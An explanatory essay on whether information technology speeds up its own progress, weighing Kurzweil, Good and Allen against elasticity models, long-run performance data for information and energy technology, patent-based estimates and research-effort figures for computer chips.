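# Does information technology speed up its own progress? The claim and the evidence

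## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Information technology means the machines, programs and procedures that store, move and process information, including computer chips, compilers, networks and, more recently, AI models. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, traced exponential growth in the industry back about 100 years and put the doubling time of storage and processing at 18 months. Some forecasters attribute this unusual growth to the nature of the technology. They argue that it consists more of mathematics and organisation than of matter, that engineers use its products to make the next ones, and that each advance lowers the barriers to another. If they are right, progress in information technology speeds itself up in a way that progress in steelmaking or farming does not.

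The argument contains four propositions, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Matter limits information technology less than it limits other technologies, because people can copy an algorithm or a way of organising work at almost no cost.
2. Information technology is an input to its own research.
3. This feedback is strong enough to keep progress going at the same rate, or to speed it up, without growing effort from outside.
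4. Each advance lowers the cost of making the next.

Most of the serious disagreement is about proposition 3, which is also the hardest to test. People often defend it with evidence that is only about cheap copying or the use of computers in research.

### Cheap copies and home-made tools

The philosopher James Moor gave a well-known argument for proposition 1, quoted at length in *Ethics, Information, and Our "It-from-Bit" Universe* (2018). Moor calls computers "logically malleable" because people can shape them to carry out any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting the two. He concludes that the limits of computers are "largely the limits of our own creativity". Heylighen describes the physical side of the contrast in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. Every action takes some matter, energy and time, and nobody can create matter or energy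 out of nothing. But people can use the same matter better, and Heylighen sees the most spectacular gains of this sort in transmitting and processing information.

Proposition 1 fits an algorithm better than it fits the system that runs it. Copying a sorting program costs almost nothing, but running the copy takes chips and electricity, which cost much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of computing among the inputs that could limit AI progress. Software has limits too. If a program already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum performance, the best possible rewrite can at most double its speed.

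Proposition 2 is true, but it has little content until someone puts a number on it. In a *feedback loop*, what a technology produces today becomes an input to improving it tomorrow. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have such loops. Steel, for example, is used to build steelworks. Heylighen's account of self-reinforcing progress is similarly general. Greater efficiency lets people develop, test and communicate ideas with less effort and frees time and energy for research. His examples of efficiency gains include irrigation, fertilisers and cars as well as modems. So if information technology is special, the difference must be in the size of its feedback loop. Similarly, *compounding* means that progress already made raises the rate of later progress, without specifying by how much.

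### From coal to recursive self-improvement

The idea of self-accelerating technology is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought itself and wrongly predicted that technological progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

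The version tied to computers owes much to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed computer tools for intellectual work. He wanted the researchers who built the tools to use them in their own research, a strategy he later called bootstrapping. This strategy puts proposition 2 into practice, with people still doing the research.

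Three years later the mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this process without people. An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, he wrote, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote this sentence to dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine does all of the research, each improvement may be harder than the one before. Progress may also run into a *bottleneck*, an input that limits the whole process however plentiful the others become. Good's argument moves from full automation of research to self-sustaining acceleration without showing that the first leads to the second.

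The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most popular form, the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) argued that people wrongly expect progress to be linear, and that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Steady exponential growth is enough to produce roughly that total over a century, if the rate of progress doubles at the start of every decade, or about 7% growth a year. Kurzweil also made the much stronger claim that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

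His later book, as Fisher and Severini describe it, explains the pattern by a succession of technologies. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then exponentially, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A new technology then takes over, building on the old one and growing more steeply, and the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. The same name is therefore used for two laws, one with a constant rate of growth and one with a rising rate. Both describe the output of research, and the S-curves don't show how many more people and how much more money each new technology required.

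Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in texts from 2001 and 2008 and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, plausibly coined it. He was concerned with programs that could rewrite their own reasoning, because this would improve the same ability that does the rewriting, whereas better tools leave engineers' brains unchanged. The term now has too many meanings to be useful as a test. Some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology since the first stone tools. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead use *self-sustaining acceleration*, which can be checked. It means that a technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing.

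### The complexity brake

The best-known general objection is "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. It disputed Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that fast hardware would not be enough, because somebody also had to produce the software. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists the ways they considered for producing it, which were to understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They argued that science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain in time.

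Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of the "complexity brake". In the core of their reasoning, which Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories grow more complicated. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has fitted each structure in the brain to a particular job. In another passage, reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they describe the study of the brain's neural structure as "getting harder as we learn more".

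Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He first complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had cited only his 2001 essay. He also argued that the genome holds far too little information to specify a separate design for every circuit in the brain, so the brain must contain a lot of repetition and be simpler to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, identifies the crux as how the understanding needed for software grows. Kurzweil thinks this understanding is growing exponentially and will arrive in step with the hardware.

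Part of this dispute matters less now. The AI systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks on data, without a detailed theory of the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience did little to stop them. The objection still applies outside neuroscience, because chip design, compilers and machine learning may each get harder as engineers use up the easier ideas. Kurzweil's reply does not address this, since understanding can grow exponentially while the number of people needed to produce it also grows exponentially.

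Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, quantified the objection in a post that Gwern quotes. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, and 1.4 is 70% of 2. Each later successor would also be less intelligent than its designer. But on the same scale the human team, with an ability of 1, could have designed nothing above 1, so extra time or some other resource must have made up the difference, and the AI might have the same resource. The square is also an assumption, and the conclusion changes if difficulty rises more slowly, so testing the argument requires measuring the exponent.

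### A threshold between slowing and accelerating growth

Economists usually express that exponent in terms of elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which a technology's improvement each year depends on the level it has already reached and on *research effort*, the combined quantity of people, computing and other inputs that go into improving it. A high level can speed up improvement because researchers have better tools and more ideas to combine, but it can also slow improvement because the easy discoveries have already been made. The total elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to the level measures the net effect.

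The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level. With research effort fixed, that division takes one off the exponent:

growth rate = starting growth rate × (level ÷ starting level)^(elasticity − 1)

If the elasticity is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as the technology improves. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level of the technology, so growth stays exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

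Suppose a team of fixed size has technology that initially grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously, and the technology improves fourfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the growth rate is multiplied by 4^(−0.5), or one half, and falls to 10% a year. At an elasticity of 1.2, it is multiplied by 4^0.2, or about 1.32, and rises to about 26% a year.

| Total elasticity | Growth at the start | Growth after a fourfold improvement | Years to the first fourfold improvement | Years to the next one |
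|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 20% | about 26% | 6.1 | 4.6 |

These three histories are hard to tell apart in the first few years but later diverge widely. If the elasticity stayed at 1.2, the level of technology would reach infinity after 25 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that do this, but no real technology will follow the formula that far. With an elasticity below 1, progress slows but never stops. At 0.5, growth has fallen below 2% a year after a century, but the fixed team has still improved its technology 121-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the measured values in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are well below 1.

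The same arithmetic shows how proposition 4 can hold while proposition 3 fails. At an elasticity of 0.5, after the fourfold improvement, the team needs twice as long for each further 1%. But it makes twice as much absolute progress per year as it did at the start, so a step of fixed size takes half as long. Whether each advance reduces the work needed for the next therefore depends on how one measures an advance. Any elasticity above 0 is enough for steps of a fixed size, but percentage steps, which make up exponential growth, require an elasticity above 1.

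AI adds a second path by which past progress can speed up new progress. The level is now *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed result, so it doubles when half the computing suffices. Together with *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, it determines how capable an AI model is. Capable models help to find better algorithms, which closes the loop. Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of this loop as the elasticity of capabilities with respect to efficiency, times the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to capabilities. They add this product to the direct effect of past progress on new progress, and the acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct effect is 0.5 and the two elasticities in the loop are 0.5 and 0.6. The total is then 0.5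 + 0.3 = 0.8, so AI helps research but the acceleration does not sustain itself.

A total above 1 may not last either. Suppose an AI system needs two stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that stage's computation to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and the other stage becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. People can also be the bottleneck if AI handles only some parts of research, and so can *experimental compute*, the computing a laboratory uses to try out ideas rather than for the final training of a model it releases. The risk is greatest for *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, if an idea has to be shown to work at large scale before anyone can trust it.

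### Why fast progress does not settle the matter

If the team working on the earlier technology with an elasticity of 0.5 grows by 10% a year instead of staying fixed, and improvement is proportional to team size, the technology grows at a steady 20% a year for as long as the hiring continues. On a chart, its progress looks identical to that of a technology with an elasticity of 1 and a fixed team. But its growth would fade once the hiring stopped, while the other technology's growth sustains itself. The curve alone cannot distinguish the two, however steep it is and however many decades it covers. A rising growth rate doesn't prove that progress sustains itself either, since faster hiring can also produce one.

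Two ratios help to tell the cases apart. *Research productivity* is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent to obtain it. It halves every time the growing team doubles, and it stays constant for the fixed team. The *return to research* is the long-run growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the growing team, this is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. A return of 2 does not prove acceleration as long as the extra effort comes from new human recruits. But if AI systems supplied all the research effort, and that effort doubled whenever the technology did, any return above 1 would mean that progress was accelerating.

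No one has observed how computing progresses with a fixed number of researchers. *What Next?* noted in 1999 that the field's scientific literature was growing by about 15% a year, which is a fourfold increase in a decade. Papers are a product of research and only a rough measure of the effort behind it, but a constant number of people would not produce a literature that grows this fast. *What Next?* also observed that the industry had sustained its doublings by "inventing its way around each successive barrier". Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves describes the same process, but neither account estimates how much effort the inventions took.

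Any test of proposition 3 on a real technology therefore needs three measurements: how fast the technology improved, how much of the improvement came from its own products, and how much additional effort, money and computing went in. The speed of improvement is fairly easy to measure for a single program or chip. For a whole economy, the nearest equivalent is *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. It also reflects a good deal besides technology.

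What counts as outside effort depends partly on where one draws the boundary. Chip sales, for example, pay for chip research. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI raises revenue, revenue buys more computing and data, and these make AI better again, so growth in computing becomes part of the loop. A technology that improves by attracting more money does not meet the stricter definition, which holds researchers and computing fixed.

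Research effort is easy to undercount. Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth as the average growth of all inputs, weighted by their cost. If a laboratory spends half its budget on staff, whose number grows by 10% a year, and half on computing, which grows by 50%, its research effort grows by 30% a year. If its technology also improves by 30% a year, the return to research is 1. Counting only the staff would give a return of 3.

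## A century of information and energy technology compared

Proposition 1 holds that matter limits information technology less than it limits other technologies. If so, information technology should have improved faster over long periods. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this on performance records that go back to the nineteenth century. They published the figures for information technology in 2006. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) added figures for energy technology and compared the two.

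The comparison covers three functions (storing, transporting and transforming) rather than single inventions, and uses the best performance that any device had reached by a given date. For storing information, the record runs from punch cards to magnetic tape and then to magnetic and optical disks. For transforming information, which means calculating, it runs from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. The energy devices are batteries, flywheels and capacitors for storage, mainly power lines for transport, and engines, turbines and motors for transformation. Most of the measures divide a device's performance by a quantity such as its volume, weight or inflation-adjusted price.

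| Function | Information | Yearly improvement | Energy | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Data per unit of volume | 20.8% | Energy per litre | 3.7% |
| Storing | Data per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Transporting | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power × distance | 13.2% |
| Transporting | Bandwidth per km of cable and dollar | 19.1% | Power × distance per dollar | 4.3% |
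| Transforming | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Power per litre | 4.6% |
| Transforming | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Power per dollar | 6.4% |

Measured per kilogram, energy storage also improved by 2.8% a year and energy transformation by 5.3%. Koh and Magee summarise the results as 19 to 37% a year for information and 3 to 13% for energy.

Calculations per second grew 36.8% a year, doubling about every 2 years (log 2 ÷ log 1.368 = 2.2). Power per litre grew 4.6% a year, doubling about every 15 years. Over 60 years, these rates multiply calculations per second by almost 150 million and power per litre by about 15.

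The highest figure in each range comes from a measure that doesn't include cost, so a bigger machine or a longer line can raise it. Power × distance grew by 13.2% a year but by only 4.3% per dollar, because the more powerful lines also cost much more to build. Per dollar, information technology improved by 19 to 31% a year and energy technology by 3 to 6%, a clearer gap. The line costs are the weakest data here because Koh and Magee had to estimate many of them.

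Koh and Magee found that information technology improved faster than energy technology in every period for which they had data, so they reject the explanation that energy technology is older and has used up its easy improvements. Of their 14 measures, only engine power per dollar had clearly flattened, perhaps because manufacturers also had to make engines cleaner, quieter and more economical. For the other measures, new devices replaced old ones and the trend continued, much as in Kurzweil's series of S-curves. This happened with power lines and batteries as well as computers, so it doesn't distinguish information technology from energy technology.

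Exponential improvement isn't unique to information technology. Batteries also improved exponentially in Koh and Magee's data, though at only about 3% a year. The popular book *The Second Machine Age*, quoted by the AI research institute MIRI in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), claims that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices.

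### Why separate modules improve faster

Koh and Magee argue that the gap exists because information systems are more modular, meaning that engineers can redesign one part without redesigning the rest. In a less modular system, a change to one part forces changes in others, which force further changes. This takes longer even when a company assigns more engineers to it. Their explanation does not involve self-improvement.

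They take their explanation for the difference from their MIT colleague Daniel Whitney. Every energy conversion loses some energy, under the second law of thermodynamics. The best steam engines were less than 1% efficient in 1700, and steam turbines reached about 40% by 2000. At high power, engineers have to match each part to its neighbours to limit losses, and they have to control side effects on other parts. Most information systems use so little power that engineers can largely ignore both problems. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also showed in the 1940s that information can be transmitted without loss, so engineers could concentrate on raising the speed.

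The losses alone don't explain the gap because, as Koh and Magee point out, better efficiency gave energy engineers an extra way to improve their machines. They think the losses slow progress by making the parts depend on one another. This would help to explain why electrical transport of power improved by 13.2% a year and mechanical transport by only 0.7%. But the power per litre of electric motors rose by 2.6% a year, less than half the rate for combustion engines. Koh and Magee did not measure modularity directly, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled out other causes, such as differences in demand.

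### A model of parts that depend on each other

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a mathematical reason why modularity should matter. In their model, a technology consists of parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part affects the cost of *d* parts, including itself. Each attempt at innovation has three steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
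2. Draw new random costs for all *d* parts that it affects.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of those parts has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Take the simplest case, in which every part is independent (*d* = 1) and new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a current cost of 0.5, half of the attempts succeed. At 0.01, only one in a hundred does. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, but each success takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts. If an attempt affects several parts, their new costs must add up to less than the old total, and the chance of this shrinks much faster as costs fall. In the long run:

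cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ*d*))

γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and equals 1 in the simple case. Halving the cost requires twice as many total attempts if γ*d* is 1, and eight times as many if it is 3. When γ*d* is 3, each doubling of the attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in manufacturing records. If some parts have more connections than others, a few parts that rarely improve can become bottlenecks. The cost of the whole technology may then stay flat for a long time and drop suddenly when one of them improves.

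Modularity can therefore produce a gap like Koh and Magee's without a feedback loop. If the total number of attempts grows by 12% a year in two industries, costs fall by about 11% a year where γ*d* is 1 and by about 4% where it is 3. If the number of attempts per year stays fixed instead, percentage gains shrink in both industries, though more modular designs slow down less. With performance as the inverse of cost, the elasticity of yearly improvement is 1 − γ*d*, which is always below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

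The model simplifies how technologies improve. Engineers don't search at random, as the model assumes, and they often improve a technology by changing which parts depend on each other, which the model keeps fixed. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, also object that this model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing diagrams of real designs with the designs' cost histories, but that would require a way to handle γ, which is hard to measure separately.

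### Estimates from patents

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, widened the comparison to 1,757 fields, which contain 97% of the US patents in their data from 1976 to 2015. Nobody has measured performance in most of these fields, so they estimated rates of improvement from patent citations. They call a patent central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Earlier work on 30 technologies with known rates had found a correlation of 0.8 between this kind of centrality and the logarithm of the rate of improvement. Singh and colleagues applied that relationship to every field.

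Singh and colleagues estimate yearly improvement rates ranging from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. The average is 19%. Batteries and fuel cells improve by 13.3% a year, combustion engines by 14%, and oil and gas drilling by 6.5%. The 20 fastest fields all involve software, and one of them is software for controlling combustion engines. Of the 174 fields in computing and communications, 106 improve faster than 36.5% a year, their estimate for computer chips, compared with only about 6% of the other fields.

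This agrees with Koh and Magee. Singh and colleagues also suggest modularity as the reason, since programmers routinely divide software into modules. But the highest rates are the least certain. A rate of 228.8% means performance more than triples every year, and there are hardly any long records of software performance to check it against. Software patents might also be central for reasons that have little to do with how fast software improves.

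Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. They conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than research effort within the field. But the patent count is a poor test of proposition 3 because it measures the size of a field, whereas exponential improvement in McNerney and colleagues' model depends on how fast the number of attempts grows. Ideas borrowed from other fields also depend on the research done there.

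They also cite a result that is harder to dismiss. Magee and co-authors reported in 2016 that exponential improvement continued even in technologies where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This counts against the view that exponential improvement always takes exponentially growing effort, although patents are only a rough proxy for effort.

### Has information technology accelerated?

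Koh and Magee's rates are averages over many decades, so they could hide an increase. *What Next?* remarked in 1999 that progress in the information industry "seems to be accelerating". Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration in the six information series from Koh and Magee's 2006 paper. They fitted curves that could grow more slowly than an exponential, at the same pace or faster, and allowed for the tendency of errors in nearby years to be similar. In all six series, they found that doubling times had become shorter and could reject a constant rate of growth.

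The fitted curves are hyperbolas, which reach infinity at a finite date. A technology with an elasticity above 1 would follow the same kind of curve at constant research effort, so this result looks more like self-sustaining acceleration than any other in Koh and Magee's data. But a curve that switches once from one exponential rate to a higher one fitted about as well, and after a penalty for its additional parameters, it scored slightly better in five of the six series. A double exponential, the curve that Kurzweil's stronger claim implies, scored nearly as well. Nagy and colleagues could not choose between these curves and warn that a good fit to past data may not predict the future. Even if the acceleration was continuous, faster growth in research effort could have caused it.

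Acceleration may not be unique to information technology either. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms that lasted 800 years, from bows to modern firearms. This is weak evidence, because the study was designed to find a measure of performance that follows a regular trend. The kinetic energy of the projectiles, a more obvious measure, followed neither an exponential nor a faster-than-exponential trend.

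### Solar modules, DNA sequencing and capacitors

Some technologies outside computing have improved very quickly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects cost or price records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year and that of hard disks by about 44%. Among chemicals with a clear downward trend, costs fell by between 1% and 11% a year, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14%. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic rates.

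The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year. But sequencing is a doubtful counterexample because its product is information, even though it uses chemicals and instruments to read physical molecules. Its record also covers only 13 years, which is short compared with Koh and Magee's.

Solar modules are a clearer case because they deliver energy. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold decrease. Since 1980 the cost has fallen by an average of about 10% a year, a faster improvement than in any of Koh and Magee's energy measures per dollar. This shows that an energy technology can improve quickly. But polyester and acrylic fibre became cheaper at similar rates, and the cost of transistors fell five times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

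In Koh and Magee's data, the energy that capacitors store per litre grew by 21.5% a year, slightly faster than the 20.8% for information storage per unit of volume. Capacitors started from such a low level that they still stored only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries, so they don't appear in the record for energy storage as a whole. The energy that flywheels store per kilogram grew by 11.1% a year. The rate of progress in energy therefore depends heavily on the device, whereas Koh and Magee found much less variation within each information function.

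### Copying, matter and missing figures for effort

These records support the general contrast in proposition 1, but not the reason it gives. Koh and Magee measured disks, cables and calculating machines, which are all material objects, so the ease of copying an algorithm plays no direct part in their figures. A more likely reason is physical. With better control of matter, engineers can make the mark that stores a bit smaller and still store the same bit, whereas a smaller battery of the same design stores less energy.

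Testing Proposition 3 requires figures for research effort, which the comparison does not contain. Koh and Magee attribute exponential progress in both technologies to accumulated knowledge, because engineers can start each improvement from everything their predecessors learned. This compounding applies to engines as much as to computers. But Koh and Magee add that someone must keep supplying the engineering effort, which they expect companies to do as long as better products earn them more money. They describe progress as the result of deliberate human activity, not of "some autonomous force".

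*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared two explanations of falling costs, the passage of time and experience gained from production. The two are hard to separate because they predict the same curve when production grows exponentially, and they performed almost equally well on the paper's data. Singh and colleagues report that Lafond and co-authors separated them for military products of the Second World War and attributed about half of the fall in costs to each.

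Even that separation would not isolate a feedback loop, because the part associated with time can include externally funded research. For computer chips, economists have at least estimated how much research effort has grown.

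## Computer chips designed with computers

Engineers design each generation of computer chips with programs that run on the previous one. These programs, known as electronic design automation, have been used in chip making since the 1960s, which makes this the oldest feedback loop in computing that produces a physical product. It is also one of the few with estimates of research effort going back several decades.

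### From a written description to a mask

Designing a chip and preparing it for manufacture takes six main steps, and software does much of the work in each:

1. Engineers describe what the circuit should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language. They test the description in a simulator, because a mistake that survives until manufacture can mean making the chip again.
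2. A synthesis program translates the description into a list of logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each compute a simple function, and the connections between them.
3. A placement program gives every gate a position. Large ready-made blocks such as memories, known as macros, usually get their positions first.
4. A routing program lays the wires in many layers and keeps them from touching or crowding one another.
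5. Verification programs check that the layout still matches the description, that signals arrive on time and that the factory can print every shape.
6. Lithography software computes the masks, the patterned plates with which the factory projects the layout onto silicon. Many features are so small that the light would blur them, so the software works backwards from the desired pattern to a distorted one that prints correctly.

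Engineers drew the first microprocessors by hand. Intel's 8008, from the early 1970s, had 3,500 transistors, and someone who drew one transistor a minute could have finished it in about 58 hours. At that rate, a chip with 50 billion transistors would take one person more than 400,000 working years. A larger team would not solve the problem, because moving one block changes the wires and signal delays around it, which somebody would have to recalculate after every correction.

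Modern chips would not exist without computers, so Proposition 2, that information technology is an input to its own research, holds here in its strongest form. But we can't tell from this how much a *better* computer or program helps.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated how much research it took to sustain this growth. By their figures, the transistor count grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort as an "effective number of researchers", which is the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold. Because the growth rate stayed the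 same, research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level. Over the 43 years, research effort grew by about 6.7% a year, compounded continuously, and research productivity halved about every ten years.

Under this way of counting, a company's measured research effort doesn't change if it replaces its computers with faster ones at the same price. Any help from the faster computers instead raises measured research productivity, which still fell 18-fold.

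The return to research was high. Dividing 35% by 6.7% gives about 5.2. If doubling research effort doubles the yearly improvement, this corresponds to a total elasticity of 1 − 1/5.2, or about 0.8, in the 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors. This is below the threshold of 1. Had the industry kept its effort at the 1971 level, growth would have declined from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014, and the transistor count would have risen roughly a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold.

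### Disputes over the count

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object to both halves of the calculation. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say that their subject is exponential growth. Their definition is the right one for proposition 3, which is about growth rates. The alternative supports proposition 4, because it shows that adding a fixed number of transistors came to require far less research.

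The objection to the number of researchers is more serious. Guzey and colleagues make the 18-fold increase disappear in three steps:

- They count only research on semiconductors, which reduces the increase to 8-fold. Bloom and colleagues made this adjustment themselves as an alternative estimate.
- They suppose that half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. This leaves a 4-fold increase.
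- They suppose that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved to software. This leaves no increase at all.

The last two figures are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues answer that wages already correct for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay hardly reflects ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned only 1.22 times the average wage of male graduates as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard. There is some broader evidence that talent matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication of work in a growing research community is really a decline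 in average ability. But the decline in ability would have to be very large to cancel out even the 8-fold increase.

Intel dominates the spending data, so the data might instead show one company becoming inefficient while ideas stayed as easy to find. To test this, the blog Nintil left Intel out and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that make chip-making equipment. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Skilled wages nearly doubled in that time, so the effective number of researchers rose 8-fold.

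| Research effort counted | Period | Increase | Growth per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of Bloom and colleagues | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Semiconductor research only | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| TSMC and equipment makers | 1995–2015 | 8-fold | 10.5% | 3.3 |

The last column assumes that the transistor count grew by 35% a year throughout. The exact return is uncertain, but by every count the industry had to increase its effort many times over to maintain that growth rate. The cause is less clear. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that physical limits and the rising cost of each improvement both affect Moore's law and are hard to separate.

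### More transistors than engineers can use

Printing more transistors is of little use unless engineers can design something with them. ITRS's *Design* (2001) is a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which the chip industry set out its future technical needs. It describes a "design productivity gap", in which the number of available transistors grows faster than engineers' ability to use them. It also notes that the industry had invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology.

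The trade magazine Electronic Design reported that design productivity rose roughly eightfold over a decade. Under Moore's law, the transistor count rises 32-fold in the same time. At those rates, a chip that used every available transistor would take four times as much engineering work as such a chip did ten years earlier. According to the trade site SemiWiki, the roadmap's experts expected ready-made blocks, reusable in many different chips, to narrow the gap.

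The roadmap also includes an estimate of the savings from better tools. In 2001, designing the processor for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million, but it would have cost $342 million without the design innovations of the preceding eight years. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016), by Kahng, Lee and Li, gives a similar ratio from a later edition. Designing a chip for a portable consumer device cost $45.4 million in 2013, but would have cost about $1 billion if tools had stopped improving after 2000. Without innovation after 2013, the cost would reach $3.4 billion by 2028.

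These savings come from a model that assigns a productivity gain to each new tool, and some of those gains are forecasts. The comparison also assumes that companies would have designed the same chips at any price. With worse tools they would probably have built simpler chips, so the true loss would have been slower progress rather than a billion-dollar design bill. Still, a 20-fold saving is large for an industry as small as design software. Kahng and colleagues found that sales of design software and related products had stayed at just over 2% of chip sales for two decades.

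The tools did not close the gap completely. Each new generation of manufacturing (a node) should in principle let designers fit twice as many transistors into the same area. Kahng and colleagues report that leading processors had achieved only 1.6 times as many with each node since 2007. Over five nodes, that gives about a 10-fold gain instead of a possible 32-fold one.

### Fewer manufacturers and no more free speed

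Research and design account for only part of the cost. A new leading-edge fabrication plant costs around $20 billion, and according to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, that cost doubles about every four years. The number of companies manufacturing chips at or near the leading edge fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three by the mid-2020s: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Most of the money for plants doesn't appear in Bloom and colleagues' figures, because it is capital investment, not research. Moore's law therefore depended on outside growth even more than the 18-fold figure suggests, unless one counts the chip sales that pay for the plants, including recent sales to AI data centres, as part of the loop. Either way, better design software does little to make a plant cheaper to build.

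Smaller transistors also no longer speed up chips as much as they used to. *What Next?* reported in 1999 that computing performance per dollar had doubled every year since 1985. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors switched faster and used proportionally less power. After that, power leakage and heat kept manufacturers from raising clock speeds much further, so they put more processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. Nintil notes that transistor count is the most favourable measure of Moore's law and that the other measures have slowed. Research productivity would have fallen even further if progress were measured by single-core speed.

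### AlphaChip and its critics

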